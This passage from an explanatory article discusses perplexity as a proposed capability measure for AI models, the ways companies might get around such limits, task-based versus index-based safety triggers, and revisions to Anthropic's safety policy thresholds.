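Perplexity also misses some large improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Epoch's index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 during that period. Most of the progress came from training after the initial text prediction stage, especially from teaching models to reason at length. Pachocki lists this omission among the measure's weaknesses.

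Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens has to predict more text per token, so its score per token may look worse even if it predicts the whole text equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokens, where it scored 0.819. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte, which adjusts for the length of the text. They would also need a test set that everyone could use, and OpenAI's internal code is not suitable.

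Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common standard for measuring capability. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has also said it prefers tests of what models can do.

A limit on perplexity alone could also be easy to get around. A company close to the limit could stop improving its model's text prediction and instead use the computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. The model might become much more capable while its perplexity barely changed. A company could also exclude text that resembles the test from the training data, which would worsen the model's score without making it equally weak elsewhere.

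These objections are strong against using perplexity alone but weaker against OpenAI's proposal, since Pachocki, Altman and Brockman all wanted to combine perplexity with other evaluations. A perplexity limit could help catch rapid progress in text prediction, with separate limits for reasoning and dangerous skills. The companies would still have to agree on those other tests, which is probably the harder part.

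### Task triggers and index triggers

Thresholds on specific tasks are usually clearer than the slope ratio. An outsider can understand a 4-fold speed-up and may be able to repeat the test. Calculating the slope ratio requires choosing the benchmarks, the baseline, the break date and which unreleased models to include. Outsiders can't recalculate it when most of the benchmarks are internal.

An index of benchmarks stays useful longer than a single threshold. Opus 4.5 passed the training threshold six months after Opus 4 had missed it, while an index can keep rising as long as someone adds harder benchmarks. An index can also show broad acceleration that no single task would capture. However, each new set of benchmarks can change the slope, which gives the developer another chance to reach a convenient answer without changing the policy.

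The two kinds of trigger also suit different safety measures. A company can test one model on a dangerous task and withhold that model if it succeeds. A slope ratio describes a series of models over many months, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release one of them. It makes more sense as a trigger for company-wide measures, such as better security or a slower training schedule.

Setting a threshold doesn't prevent a developer from rewriting its commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define safety Level 4, including detailed tests for warning signs, before it trained models that needed Level 3. When it released Opus 4 in 2025, its policy had broad capability thresholds for Level 4 but not those tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic's policy also once listed cyberattacks as a danger that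 still needed a threshold. The February 2026 version dropped the category without setting one, although the company continued to test for it.

Some revision is necessary because the old research tasks had stopped being useful. But the developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has crossed a threshold that could slow it down. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The employees can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Amodei wants to go further and let public agencies or licensed outside testers block the training or release of a model.

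Developers that revise a rule could also keep reporting results under the old one, as they could with a corrected threshold list. For Anthropic, that would mean publishing comparisons of its current pace with both the 2018–2024 baseline and its estimate of progress without AI. If the company exceeded the threshold only on the first comparison, readers would know that the revision had changed the result.
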